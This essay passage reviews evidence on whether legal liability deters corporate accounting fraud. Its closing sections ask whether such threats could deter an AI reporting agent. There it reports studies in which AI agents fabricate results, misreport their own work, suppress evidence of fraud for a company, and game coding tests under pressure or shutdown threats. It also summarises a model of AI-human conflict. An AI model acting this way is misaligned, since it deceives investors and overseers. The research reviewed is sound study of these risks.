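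The state laws had a similar effect. Berger and Lee estimate that the probability of fraud fell by 11.5% when companies first became subject to the laws, and by more where the rewards were larger. Companies took an average of two to three years to respond, according to *Do Corporate Whistleblower Laws Deter Accounting Fraud?*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog account of Lee's earlier research.

Wiedman and Zhu (2023), in *The deterrent effect of the SEC Whistleblower Program*, also found less financial reporting fraud after the programme began. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (2018) summarises an earlier version of the research, in which abnormal (discretionary) accruals fell by about 11% between 2006 and 2014. They fell by significantly more at US companies than at Canadian ones, but did not fall significantly at US health-care companies,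 whose employees could already earn rewards under a federal law on false claims. A general recovery from the financial crisis would probably have affected health-care companies too.

Both studies used statistical signs of fraud rather than proven cases. The F-score measures how closely a company's accounts resemble those of companies caught in the past, so it could miss fraud by an officer careful enough to make the accounts look different. But the two studies used different comparison groups and still agreed, which makes it more likely that the programme itself was responsible.

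The threat may have worked through people other than the officers. Wiedman and Zhu attribute the improvement to better internal whistleblower programmes and more capable audit committee members, and find that companies with weak internal programmes changed the most. Berger and Lee point out that even honest managers may tighten controls, because they don't know what frauds their employees could report. A higher chance of detection can therefore improve a company's accounts through people who never intended to misreport, whereas a longer prison sentence for a false certificate mainly affects those who did.

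### The company's exposure and the officer's own

Nearly all these studies vary the risk to the company. A tougher court exposes the company, its insurers and its officers to lawsuits, and a better-funded review office examines the company's filings. Reports may improve because officers fear for their own money and careers, or because directors supervise them more closely to protect the company. If closer supervision explains the improvement, fining companies might work as well as threatening executives with personal liability.

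The class action results are the hardest to attribute to officers' fear of paying, because officers rarely contribute to settlements. Hopkins cites Gary Winnick, founder of the telecoms company Global Crossing, who made one of the largest personal payments. He paid $55 million, after earning more than $730 million by selling shares before the company collapsed. If lawsuits deter misreporting, they must do so mainly through their effects on officers' jobs and reputations or on the company.

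*Vicarious Liability for Managerial Myopia* (Spindler, 2017) uses a theoretical model to explain how fining a company could deter its manager from misreporting. Shareholders decide how much of the manager's pay comes in shares. Share-based pay encourages him to work harder but also to misreport. If shareholders expect to bear the fines, they have a reason to limit it. The manager would then gain less by misreporting, even though he never pays a fine himself. This depends on shareholders being able to account for the risk of misreporting when they set his pay.

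Temple University's *Relative Liability Exposure for Negligence and Financial Reporting Quality* also tests company liability. Between 2000 and 2015 some states abandoned a rule that had limited auditors' ability to blame a careless client. This shifted more of the legal risk to clients without threatening their officers with prison. The clients then paid higher audit fees and were less likely to restate their accounts, which suggests that they bought better audits.

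A few researchers have studied changes in the legal liability of individuals. Between 1986 and 2002, all 50 states passed laws that reduced the liability of directors who were not executives, but often left the liability of executives on the board unchanged. Basu and Liang (2019), in *Director–Liability–Reduction Laws and Conditional Conservatism*, found that companies then became slower to record bad news in their profits, and attributed this to weaker supervision by those directors. This is the most relevant evidence on how personal liability affects accounts, but it concerns the directors who supervise the officers, not the officers who certify the report.

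A 2009 German law required D&O insurance to leave managers with a personal deductible, an amount they must pay before the insurance covers the rest. Lin, Officer and colleagues found in *Is Skin in the Game a Game Changer?* that shares in the affected companies rose around the first announcement of the change. Investors apparently expected managers to behave better with some of their own money at risk. The rise in share prices does not show whether managers then reported more honestly, a limitation shared by the studies of certification in August 2002.

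The clearest recent evidence that executives respond to personal liability comes from a study of pollution. *Real Effects of Personal Liability* (Bucourt, 2026) examines a landmark Canadian court case that made directors and executives more worried about paying out of their own pockets for toxic releases. Perceived risk rose more in some provinces than in others because their legal systems differ, so Bucourt could use a difference-in-differences comparison. Releases of toxic chemicals fell by 23%. Large companies invested in cleaner technology, while small ones reduced their operations.

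Bucourt's result shows that personal liability can strongly affect what a company does, but it may not apply to financial reporting. Cutting pollution usually costs the company money, and executives can order it openly. An officer who misreports conceals it, often to protect his own pay or job, so he may have more to gain from breaking the law and be less likely to be caught.

Weber, Xu and Zhang (2026) found in *When the SEC Watches More Closely, Do Companies Take Fewer Risks?* that stronger SEC oversight can make managers more cautious, especially when they are worried about their careers. This suggests that scrutiny affects managers partly through their own prospects, although the study measured how much risk companies took, not whether their accounts were honest.

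In November 2021, a court in Guangzhou, China, ordered the drugmaker Kangmei Pharmaceutical to pay 2.46 billion yuan ($385 million) to 55,326 investors over its false accounts, and held executives and directors personally liable. According to Mak and Loo (2021), the finance chief, Zhuang Yiqing, was among those jointly liable for the entire sum, so investors could in principle pursue any one of them for all of it. Five independent directors, four of them university professors, were liable for between 123 million and 246 million yuan. Before then, the largest fine on any outside director had been 200,000 yuan, according to Yicai Global's *Outside Directors of Chinese Firms Are Getting Hard to Find*.

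Fortune's *A Chinese court fined five independent directors hundreds of millions of dollars* (2021) reported that independent directors had resigned from at least 20 listed companies within ten days of the judgment. Some may have left because they suspected problems at their companies, and others because their modest fees no longer justified the risk. The judgment applied to the whole country at once and followed a notorious scandal, so a later improvement in Chinese accounts would not by itself show that personal liability was the cause.

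India offers better evidence about who leaves. In *Does Personal Liability Deter Individuals from Serving as Independent Directors?*, Naaraayanan and Nielsen (2020) studied a reform that introduced personal liability for independent directors. Directors with relevant expertise were more likely to leave, and their departures lowered company value by 1.16%. Heavy personal liability can drive away some of the people best able to notice misreporting. Finance chiefs earn much more from their jobs than independent directors do, so they are probably less likely to resign over the same risk.

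A direct test would change officers' legal risk without changing the company's. The Ninth Circuit's 2016 decision in *SEC v. Jensen*, on false certificates and clawbacks, may have created the conditions for one. It increased the risk to chief executives and finance chiefs in the nine western states without making the company liable for anything new. Researchers could compare restatements there with restatements elsewhere, as Hopkins did for 1999. But the SEC brings so few certification cases that many officers may never have noticed the change, so a finding of no effect would be weak evidence about whether liability deters officers when the SEC enforces it.

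## Looking for misconduct that moved elsewhere

Most tests of deterrence measure false accounts, so they cannot show whether officers who gave up accrual manipulation switched to real earnings management, which is lawful but can cost shareholders more. In the survey by Graham and colleagues, 80% of executives said they would cut research, advertising or maintenance to meet a target, and more than half said they would delay a new project, even if this slightly reduced the company's value.

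Researchers have to distinguish this switch from ordinary business decisions. If a company cancels research because it was failing, its accounts will look the same as if officers had made the switch.

### Detecting real earnings management

Cohen, Dey and Lys (2007), in *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, a draft of their 2008 article, examined 8,157 companies from 1987 to 2005. For each industry and year, they estimated the costs and cash flow that a company with given sales would normally have. They treated the remainder as abnormal:

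**abnormal amount = actual amount − amount predicted from sales**

They applied this to three figures. The last column of the table shows how each changed during 2002–2005, after allowing for its long-run trend.

| Figure | Effect of manipulation | Change after 2002, as a share of assets |
|---|---|---|
| Cash flow from operations | Falls with discounts and overproduction, rises with spending cuts | +0.7% |
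| Production cost (cost of goods sold plus growth in unsold stock) | Rises relative to sales with discounts and overproduction | +3.2% |
| Discretionary spending (research, advertising, selling and administration) | Falls with spending cuts | −1.1% |

Overproduction is the least obvious of these methods. Suppose a factory has fixed costs of $10 million a year and sells 100,000 machines. If it makes 100,000, each machine is assigned $100 of fixed cost. If it makes 125,000, each is assigned $80, so $8 million is charged against the machines it sells and the other $2 million is included in the recorded value of the unsold stock. Profit rises by $2 million, although the company has sold no more machines and has paid for the materials in 25,000 unsold ones. The measure of production cost captures overproduction because it includes the growth in stock.

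### Accruals down, production costs up

Discretionary accruals, the usual sign of accrual manipulation, were above their long-run trend by 2.7% of assets in 2000 and 2001. From 2002 to 2005 they were below it by 1.5% of assets, and most of the decline was in accruals that raise profit. Over the same period, production costs rose and discretionary spending fell, which is consistent with officers switching from accruals to other methods. Cash flow rose slightly, which fits spending cuts but not discounts or overproduction.

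The change also appeared at companies with an obvious reason to manipulate earnings. Discretionary accruals fell from 7.3% of assets before the act to 5.2% after it at companies that narrowly avoided reporting a loss, and from 3.2% to 2.4% at those that met analysts' forecasts or beat them by no more than a cent a share. A combined measure of real earnings management rose in both groups.

That combined measure is hard to trust. Cohen and colleagues describe it as the sum of the three standardised figures, so overproduction raises it but a cut in research lowers it. After they controlled for executives' pay and other factors, it was 0.031 above trend in 2000 and 2001 and 0.032 above trend afterwards, so almost all of the increase came before the act. Companies that narrowly reached their targets also scored lower on it than other companies, both before and after 2002, the opposite of what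 one would expect. The separate figures for production cost and discretionary spending are better evidence, because they moved in the expected direction only after 2001.

The method would also have missed much of any cut in research that every company in an industry made together, because Cohen and colleagues recalculated the normal level each year from that year's companies. They also do not attribute the fall in accrual manipulation to the act alone.

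Later researchers have only partly confirmed the switch. In *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020) supported many of the original conclusions but had mixed success replicating the results. They found that the trends depended on some research design choices and that substitution between accrual and real earnings management was weaker after the act.

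*Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods* directly contradicts the original finding. In that study, both kinds of manipulation fell soon after the reforms. Real earnings management stayed lower, but accrual manipulation eventually returned to its old level. If that is right, the reforms did not push officers into wasteful decisions, but their effect on the accounts did not last. Because the results conflict, the claim that the act caused officers to switch is plausible but unproven.

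### When lawsuits discourage both

Huang, Roychowdhury and Sletten (2020), in *Does litigation encourage or deter real earnings management?*, found that officers used more real earnings management after the 1999 Silicon Graphics ruling made class actions harder to bring in nine western states. If officers had been using it because accrual manipulation was too dangerous, they should have used less when the risk of litigation fell.

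The researchers compared western companies with others over the four years before and after the ruling. They reversed the sign of discretionary spending so that a higher score always meant more manipulation, and left out cash flow because different methods of manipulation push it in opposite directions. Western companies' scores rose relative to those of companies elsewhere by about a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely companies differ), which is a modest change for a typical company.

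The technology crash seems unlikely to explain the result, which held when Huang and colleagues excluded high-technology companies and when they compared only companies within 40 miles of the border between the western states and their neighbours. The two groups had also followed similar trends before the ruling.

Their explanation is that officers have to justify what they did. Courts rarely second-guess business decisions, so investors can more easily sue over a false explanation for overproducing or cutting research than over the decision itself. In 2009 and 2010, analysts and auditors suspected Green Mountain Coffee of overproducing to reduce its reported costs, while its managers described business as "booming". When the company began to miss its targets, investors sued, alleging that managers had misrepresented demand and that officials had hidden and destroyed expired stock. The company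 settled in 2018 for $36.5 million. Hospira, a medical-products company, paid $60 million in 2014 to settle claims that it had described damaging cuts to quality control as removing waste.

If this explanation is right, real earnings management should have risen most at companies whose managers sounded too positive. To test this, Huang and colleagues subtracted the number of negative words from the number of positive ones in annual reports and earnings releases, then adjusted the result for the company's performance. Real earnings management rose more at companies with an unusually positive tone, and at those that forecast higher profits than analysts expected.

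Honest optimism about demand would not explain where the increase occurred, although it would also lead managers to build up inventory and speak cheerfully. The increase was concentrated at companies that met or beat expectations, and was largest at those that did so by less than two cents a share. It was also larger where executives had made opportunistic sales of their own shares. Companies that missed expectations by a wide margin showed no significant change.

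Among western companies, real earnings management rose more where discretionary accruals were lower, so individual officers may still have substituted one for the other. On average, though, lawsuits seem to have restrained both.

The difference from the 2002 reforms may come from what the liability covers. An officer who cancels a useful project can still sign his certificate truthfully. If he then tells investors that the project had no future, a class action can cover that remark, but the certificate covers it only if it also appears in the periodic report. Liability for explanations as well as figures may therefore make it harder for officers to switch to other misconduct.

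### A model of the trade-off

Terry, Whited and Zakolyukina (2022), in *Information versus Investment*, built a model to estimate what happens as lying becomes more costly. The penalty in it falls on the manager rather than the company, so it resembles personal liability more closely than most of the evidence from real companies does. The model works as follows:

1. Each year a manager decides how much to invest in research and other intangible assets. The investment creates new products next year, but accounting rules charge it against this year's profit.
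2. He also decides how far to misstate the accounts. Reported profit equals operating profit, minus investment, plus random accounting noise, plus the change in the total overstatement on the books, so he can keep boosting profit only by adding to that total.
3. He benefits from the company's cash flow, so he wants good investments. But he also earns a bonus for reaching a profit target, and loses out if profits are volatile.
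4. If he misstates, there is a fixed chance each year that he is caught. He must then correct the accounts and pay a penalty with a fixed part and a part that grows with the square of the overstatement, so doubling the overstatement quadruples that part.
5. Ordinary investors see only reported profit, while a better-informed intermediary profits at their expense. The less reported profit reveals about the company's true value, the higher the return it must offer to attract investors. That return is its cost of capital.

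Suppose the penalty rises. Managers misstate less, profits become more informative, and the cost of capital falls. But managers still want the bonus, so as the penalty keeps rising, they rely more on changing investment. To keep profits smooth, they cut investment after bad luck and often spend too much after good luck. Eventually, reported profit becomes accurate but less informative. If every company reaches $100 million by adjusting its research budget, investors can learn little from that figure about which businesses are doing well.

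Terry and colleagues fitted the model to US companies and their restatements from 1999 to 2015. They then compared the estimated penalty with two extreme cases.

| | Estimated penalty | Penalty so high that nobody misstates | No bonus or smoothing incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of capital | 8.22% | 8.56% | 8.08% |
| Change in average company value | – | −5.7% | +2.4% |
| Change in social welfare | – | +0.1% | −0.02% |

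Eliminating misreporting through punishment therefore makes companies less valuable. In the other versions of the model, the loss ranged from 4.4% to 8.3%. The overall effect on society is small, because managers invest more on average, though with poor timing, and other companies benefit from the new ideas. BFI's *Information versus Investment* (2022), a summary from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, concludes that a little lying could be useful if it lets managers leave good investments undisturbed.

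In the model, penalties tougher than the estimated ones would still increase company value and social welfare. Company value peaks when the part of the penalty that grows with the overstatement is about 2.3 times its estimated level, and social welfare peaks at about 2.6 times. As the penalty rises towards those levels, the gain from more honest accounts outweighs the damage to investment.

These multiples don't translate into years of prison. Terry and colleagues inferred the penalty from how companies behave, and their estimate is very small. A manager caught with a typical overstatement loses the equivalent of 1.3% of average profits, and the chance of being caught is 1.3% a year. Missing the target hurts the manager as much as a 3.7% fall in profits. Officers whom the SEC or the DOJ pursued lost far more than the estimated penalty, usually including their jobs.

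The model also fits the data poorly on the measure that matters most here, predicting that caught companies misstated their accounts by an average of 22% of sales when the real figure was 9%. It may therefore exaggerate how much manipulation would shift into investment under a tougher penalty. Its results suggest that penalties were slightly heavier and detection no better after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act than before, but the estimates for the earlier period are far too imprecise to support that.

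In years when companies overstated their accounts, their intangible investment was about 2.5% lower than it otherwise would have been. This supports the idea that officers can use misreporting and wasteful cuts at the same time, so a company that has stopped one has not necessarily taken up the other.

### Honest officers who avoid risk

Liability can also change the decisions of officers who would never misreport. An officer who approves a risky drug trial commits no offence if the trial fails and he reports the failure truthfully. But investors often sue after a sharp fall in the share price, and risky projects make such falls more likely. If he turns down a good project for this reason, the law has over-deterred him. Weber and colleagues found that managers became more cautious under closer SEC oversight, which is consistent with this concern.

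Huang and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Lin, Liu and Manso, which similarly found that innovation increased when the threat of derivative suits fell. This result may not apply to certification, because derivative suits can challenge how officers run the company, while certification concerns what they report. Huang and colleagues also found that real earnings management rose when derivative suits became harder to bring. The reduced threat of lawsuits may have encouraged some managers to innovate and others to sacrifice long-term value to meet a target.

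The fall in discretionary spending after 2002 could be a sign of over-deterrence. The accounts look the same whether an officer drops a research project because he is honest but nervous or because he wants to reach a target. One result in Cohen and colleagues favours the explanation that officers were trying to reach targets. After the act, abnormal discretionary spending fell further at companies whose executives held more share options that they could not yet exercise, and who therefore had more to gain from a high share price. But a fall in investment or risk-taking after 2002 is as hard to attribute to the act as an improvement in the accounts.

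Taking less risk is not always a loss, because executives whose options pay out only if the share price rises may take gambles that shareholders would refuse. A study of over-deterrence therefore has to show both that officers took fewer risks and that they gave up worthwhile projects.

Terry and colleagues leave this problem out. The manager in their model is indifferent to risk and faces punishment only if he has misstated the accounts. If honest officers also fear punishment, the best penalty is probably lower than the model implies.

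### Two results of the same penalty

Suppose 100 companies are each about to miss their profit target by $2 million. At 40 of them the finance chief misstates the accounts, at 10 he cancels a research project, and at 50 he reports the shortfall. Each project would have cost $2 million and been worth $5 million, so cancelling it loses $3 million in value. Suppose also that each misstatement costs investors and the company $1 million, through mistaken trades and more expensive capital.

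A stricter penalty then halves the number of misstatements. Of the 20 officers it deters, 15 cancel research instead in the first case, but only four do in the second.

| | Before | Most switch | Few switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that misstate | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Companies that cancel research | 10 | 25 | 14 |
| Companies that report the shortfall | 50 | 55 | 66 |
| Cost of misstatements | $40 million | $20 million | $20 million |
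| Cost of cancelled research | $30 million | $75 million | $42 million |
| **Total cost** | **$70 million** | **$95 million** | **$62 million** |

The penalty reduces the total cost only if

**share of deterred officers who switch < cost of a misstatement ÷ cost of a cancelled project**

Here the limit is one in three. For a more serious fraud, the limit can be higher. If each misstatement cost $4 million, the penalty would reduce the total cost even if all 20 officers switched. An officer hiding billions of dollars of costs is also unlikely to find enough research to cancel. A penalty is therefore most likely to do more harm than good for small misstatements, such as a bad-debt estimate that is one percentage point too low.

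A regulator that counted only misstatements would see the same fall, from 40 to 20, in both cases. To tell the cases apart, it would also have to track research, production and other spending at companies that narrowly reach their targets.

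## Asking whether the threat can work on an AI system

Suppose the company that is $2 million short of its profit target no longer leaves the bad-debt estimate to its finance chief. It gives the job to an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. The agent reads the customer records, prepares the accounts and reports how the quarter compared with the target. The records support an estimate of 5%, but the agent uses 4%, which brings profit to exactly $100 million. The two officers still have to certify the report, so the law can still threaten them. To deter the agent as well, a threat would need:

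1. a legal person for a court to charge;
2. something for that person to lose;
3. an expectation of losing it, from memory or from what happened to others;
4. a choice that changes because of the expectation.

A finance chief comes with all four. For an AI system, people would have to create each one.

### Charging an AI system

Current law treats an AI system as property. However capable the system is, it has no rights or duties of its own, and its owner may copy, change or delete it, as Salib and Goldstein (2026) explain in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. The SEC therefore cannot sue the bad-debt agent, and the DOJ cannot prosecute it.

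Legislatures could make AI systems legal persons, as they once did with companies. *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (Hallevy, 2010) proposed three models of criminal liability, one of which would hold the AI system itself liable. In 2017 a European Parliament report asked the European Commission to consider "electronic personality" for robots, and more than 150 experts signed a letter opposing the idea. An owner might not need a new law. *Remedies for Robots* (Lemley and Casey, 2019) quotes the argument that anyone can make an algorithm a legal person by putting it in control of a limited liability company. But a court could then take only what that company owned, which might be nothing.

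The history of companies also supports the idea less than it seems to. Shruti Rajagopalan, in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), points out that nonhuman legal persons have existed for two thousand years, from Roman associations to Hindu idols and modern corporations. All of them have acted through human officeholders whom the law could find, question, prosecute and replace. Certification relies on the same arrangement, since two people sign a company's report.

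A fraud case against an AI system would require scienter as well as legal personality. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) suggests that a court could look for intention by asking whether a system adjusts its behaviour to make an outcome more likely. Investigators could apply this test to accounts by rerunning the agent on the same customer records with different profit shortfalls, which they cannot do with a finance chief's decision. If the agent estimated bad debts at 5% every time, it would appear to be following the records. If it chose 4% when profit was $2 million short and 3.5% when profit was $3 million short, it would be adjusting its estimate to reach the profit target.

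Abbott and Sarch accept that punishment would probably not deter current AI systems. They argue that it might still deter developers, owners and users, who would lose a valuable system if a court ordered its destruction. Their argument concerns "Hard AI Crimes", in which no identifiable person is to blame. But a court could take the same amount of money directly from the owner without creating a new kind of defendant. Abbott and Sarch ultimately oppose punishing AI because it would require radical changes to criminal law, and because AI systems that began with only legal duties might gradually acquire rights. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, possibly with wider civil liability.

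In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that the law should apply objective standards to AI, such as whether the conduct was reasonable. Current AI agents, they argue, do not have intentions in the way humans do, so a law that depends on intention could leave the use of AI immune from liability. Under an objective standard, investors in the bad-debt example would have to show that 4% was an unreasonable estimate, but not that anyone knew it was false.

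An objective standard would remove a protection that honest companies now have. Courts have refused to treat every accounting error as evidence of fraud, but under an objective standard a company could face a claim over an agent's mistake even though the same claim would fail if a human accountant had made the mistake. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) also questions whether the law has to abandon intention. It cites experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and formed new strategies, and argues that courts could treat some AI conduct as intentional for particular purposes without making the system a legal person. Both approaches could help a court decide whether a company is liable for a false report, but they would change the agent's next report only if the company responded by changing the agent.

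### What an AI system could lose

When an officer is caught misreporting, most of his losses come from his shares and his job, and only a small part from the SEC's penalties. An AI system has no good equivalent for any of these losses.

| Officer's loss | Nearest equivalent for an AI system | Why it is weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the value of his shares | None | The system owns nothing |
| Salary and career | The company stops using the system | It earns no salary, and other companies may still use the same model |
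| Fines and clawbacks | A fine on its owner | Somebody else pays |
| Prison | Suspension | The system can resume later exactly as it was |
| Officer-and-director bar | A ban on using the model for financial reports | The ban protects investors but takes nothing the system values |
| Disgrace | Lost customers for its developer | The developer bears the loss |

The most severe sanction Lemley and Casey discuss is the "robot death penalty", shutting down a harmful system. They see no logic in shutting down one copy while others run the same code, so the order would have to cover every copy. If the bad-debt agent ran on a widely used AI model, a court would have to withdraw that model from thousands of other customers because of one company's accounts. They think courts should rarely do this, partly because a shutdown also ends whatever the system does well.

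Shutdown also fails as a threat if it would happen anyway. In the formula G > p × L, the loss L is how much worse off a misreporter is when caught than if he had been honest. An honest finance chief usually keeps his job, but companies routinely replace working software when a better version appears. If a company replaced its reporting agent every year, the agent would often be gone before anyone discovered the false report, since the estimate that one corporate fraud in three comes to light covers about two years. In those cases, even a system designed to keep itself in use would lose nothing by misreporting.

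Salib and Goldstein make a similar argument about future AI systems with human-level abilities. They write about catastrophic conflict between such systems and humans and do not discuss financial reporting. In their basic model, each side scores 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one side attacks, it scores 5,000 and the other scores zero. Each side therefore scores higher by attacking, whatever the other does. A legal penalty does not change this, because the AI system already expects humans to shut it down or reprogram it.

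Legal rights could give an AI system something to lose. Salib and Goldstein propose that advanced AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm done to them. Both sides could then gain more from continued trade than from conflict, and the law could make these rights conditional on good behaviour. Salib and Goldstein doubt that AI systems would believe a promise not to shut them down, because anything the promise gave them would come at humans' expense. Humans who expected the systems to grow more powerful would also have a reason to break the promise and strike first.

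The most serious objection to this proposal is that owning property would let AI systems gain enough power to stop cooperating. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights matter mainly for systems strong enough to threaten humans but too weak to win without heavy losses. They argue that conflict with such systems would be almost certain without rights, so at worst rights would delay it. The bad-debt agent is not that kind of system. Salib and Goldstein class today's AI systems as low-powered, meaning humans can reliably control them, and expect rights to make little difference to the danger from such systems.

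Owning property would create another problem for financial reporting, because the agent could then gain money by misreporting, an incentive that an agent with no property lacks. Suppose the agent has an account worth $1 million, which it forfeits if anyone detects a false report, and receives $50,000 each time the company meets its target. If it maximises the expected value of the account, it will misreport whenever the chance of detection is below 5%.

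### Punishment, retraining and withdrawal

A company that discovered the false estimate would probably retrain the agent or stop using it. Either step could prevent another false report, but not by threatening the agent.

Developers often train AI models by reinforcement learning, in which they score a model's outputs and adjust its internal settings to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Engineers may call a low score a "penalty", but the adjustment works whether or not the model anticipates it. A criminal penalty is also meant to deter people who have not been punished themselves. A finance chief can read about another officer's prison sentence and decide to be more careful. Such a case changes an AI system's behaviour only if the news reaches the system, and people largely control how that happens. Most models' settings stay fixed while they are in use, so an agent carries lessons from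 one task to the next only if its operator has given it some form of memory.

Withdrawing an AI model from use resembles an officer-and-director bar, but it may work less well because a developer could release a nearly identical model under a new name. A ban would therefore have to define how much a model must change before companies may use it again.

Abbott and Sarch consider whether reprogramming or shutting down an AI system could count as punishment. They use the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's definition, which requires pain or other consequences "normally considered unpleasant". Although they assume that AI systems feel nothing, they suggest that shutdown might qualify because people would normally consider it unpleasant. It might also set back a system's interests, if having a function is enough to have interests. Other philosophers hold that only beings with beliefs and desires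 have interests in the relevant sense. This dispute matters more for whether punishing an AI system makes moral sense than for deterrence, which requires only that the prospect of a sanction changes a choice.

### Writing the penalty into the system

According to Lemley and Casey, a legal penalty can deter a robot only if somebody has included the penalty's cost in the robot's algorithm. They give the example of a self-driving car at a red light. The programmer can either write an absolute rule against crossing on red or give crossing a negative weight, so that the car compares the risk of a fine or an accident with the benefit of arriving sooner. They expect most systems to use weights, because rules have exceptions that programmers cannot list in advance. A car that uses weights would resemble what the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes called the "bad man", who cares about the law only for its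 material consequences.

An AI agent given accurate figures could still file a false financial report. Suppose a programmer enters a $4 million gain from misreporting and a 10% chance of losing $20 million. The expected loss is $2 million, so an agent that maximises the company's expected profit will file the false report. Some officers facing the same figures would refuse on principle, but the agent would refuse only if somebody had trained or programmed it to.

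The programmer could instead enter a 100% chance of detection. The expected sanction would rise to $20 million, and the agent would report honestly. But it would report just as honestly if the SEC stopped bringing cases, so the real threat of enforcement would no longer affect its decision. An absolute rule against false figures would avoid the calculation, but somebody would have to define "false" for estimates that depend on judgement.

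Lemley and Casey wrote in 2019, before companies built agents on today's large language models, which learn to produce text from many examples. These models have no single setting where an engineer can enter the size of a fine. Lemley and Casey anticipated part of this problem. They warned that engineers would struggle to predict how a prohibition would interact with the other rules in a system that develops its own algorithms. Developers can describe the penalty in a language model's instructions or train the model on examples, then test whether its behaviour changes.

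### Experiments on AI agents under pressure

In 2023 Scheurer and colleagues gave a language model a simulated trading task in which it could use inside information, and varied the stated risk of being caught. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of research papers written by AI agents, cites their work as evidence that language models can strategically misreport their own actions under pressure. Models have improved greatly since 2023, but agents still produce false reports.

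*Beyond fabrication* reviews several tests in which agents reported on their own work, which is close to what a reporting agent would do. In one, the 2025 benchmark MLR-Bench, coding agents produced invented or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases inspected. A 2026 study found 114 failures of integrity, most of which involved work the agents had never done or numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence. Some of these failures may be errors rather than deception, but either would mislead an investor who relied on the numbers.

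*I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested 16 models as agents instructed to maximise a company's profit. In most instances, they suppressed evidence of fraud and violent crime. The scenario was artificial, but it shows that a system with no salary or shares may still conceal wrongdoing to benefit the company it works for.

An employer can get dishonest work from an AI agent without asking for it. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes agents that behaved worse when given a vague performance incentive than when given an explicit order. In one test, an agent had to flag legal risks in contracts, but a later automated check rejected any report containing terms such as "penalties" or "high risk". Under an explicit order, the agent reported the risks accurately. Under a performance incentive, it did not point out that the check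 conflicted with its task. The benchmark suggests that an order can trigger a model's training to refuse, whereas an incentive presents the same misconduct as the solution to a problem. Finance departments often work under vague incentives too, since a chief executive is more likely to say that the company must reach $100 million than to ask for a false estimate.

Several recent experiments also threaten agents, but for failure rather than dishonesty. *CoffeeBench* (2026) has agents run competing coffee roasters in a simulated economy. It found no misconduct when the agents simply tried to maximise profit. It then set a revenue target of $20,000, higher than any model had reached without a target, and told each agent, "Miss it, you are replaced." *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of deception by AI agents, includes a condition in which the system will permanently retire an assistant that contradicts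 what the user expects to hear. These threats resemble a board's threat to dismiss a finance chief who misses his target. They increase the pressure to misreport, so an agent's response to them cannot show whether a penalty would deter it from lying.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) applies a theory from criminology to AI agents that cheat. The agents had 20 small coding tasks whose tests contradicted the written specification, so they could pass only by departing from their instructions. Some also received a history of failure or a threat of shutdown. In their written reasoning, the agents that cheated almost always recognised the conflict, and a third of them considered whether they would be caught.

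A single sentence stating the norm ended the cheating in every model, with or without the added pressure. The agents faced no penalty, which suggests that clear instructions may matter more than threats. But the coding tasks had a written specification, whereas an agent told to estimate bad debts honestly would still have to decide which estimates are honest.

### Why a response to a threat is not proof of deterrence

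A better test of deterrence would keep the profit target the same and vary only the stated chance of being caught and the stated penalty for misreporting. If agents told of a 50% chance of an audit misreported half as often as agents told of a 5% chance, the result would be useful, but it would not prove that the higher chance of punishment had deterred them.

A language model learns from human writing, in which people who expect an audit tend to be more careful. Its developers then train it further on examples of acceptable conduct. Mentioning an audit may bring out this trained behaviour even though the system has nothing to lose. Researchers could check by threatening the system with prison, which is impossible to impose on it. If that threat made it as careful as the mention of an audit did, it would probably be responding to the words rather than weighing a loss.

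Training also shapes an officer's caution, through his upbringing and professional education, but his fear of punishment can change with the real risk. If the SEC brings more cases and he hears about them, he has more reason to be careful. An AI agent's caution depends on how its developer trained it and what its operator tells it. A new version might no longer respond to the mention of an audit, even if the law and the chance of detection had not changed. An operator who wanted a flattering report could also leave the audit out of the instructions.

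### Whether an AI system could be more honest than an officer

Deterrence matters less if the system is honest without it. An AI agent normally has no bonus to earn, no shares to sell and no earlier lie to protect. Developers can train it to report accurately, and its operator can record everything it does. Lemley and Casey note that robots, unlike people, always follow a law that their programming makes absolute, and that they may also weigh the costs of their actions better. A company might therefore get more honest accounts from a well-trained agent than from a finance chief who tells the truth only because he fears prison.

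*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into a proposal for building AI agents that obey human laws. O'Keefe's earlier *Law-Following AI 1* defines such a system as one designed to comply rigorously with a set of laws as if they applied to it as they do to a human. It would comply whether or not the person it works for wanted it to. If the finance chief told it to find $2 million, it would refuse to use an estimate that the records did not support. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) explains that under the proposal an AI agent could have legal duties without the full rights of a legal person.

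The main difficulty is checking whether the training worked. An agent may refuse an explicit order to falsify the accounts and still lower the estimate when its instructions mention only a target, as the benchmark on performance incentives suggests. Developers would need to test the agent under many kinds of pressure, including in situations that were not part of its training, and repeat the tests whenever they changed the model.

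Even if the agent obeyed the law, it could still harm shareholders. It could refuse to change the bad-debt estimate but recommend cancelling a research project that costs $2 million and is worth $5 million. Cancelling the project is legal and would also bring profit to $100 million. To prevent this, the agent's developer or operator would have to give it a broader goal than compliance, such as telling the board what each way of reaching the target would cost.

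The company's incentives would remain too. *The AI-Fraud Diamond* (2025), which adapts a standard theory of why people commit fraud, argues that with AI the pressure to commit fraud comes from the organisation. A company may configure a system to deceive investors or regulators. An honest model would resist some instructions to deceive, but the company could choose a different model or give the honest one false records.

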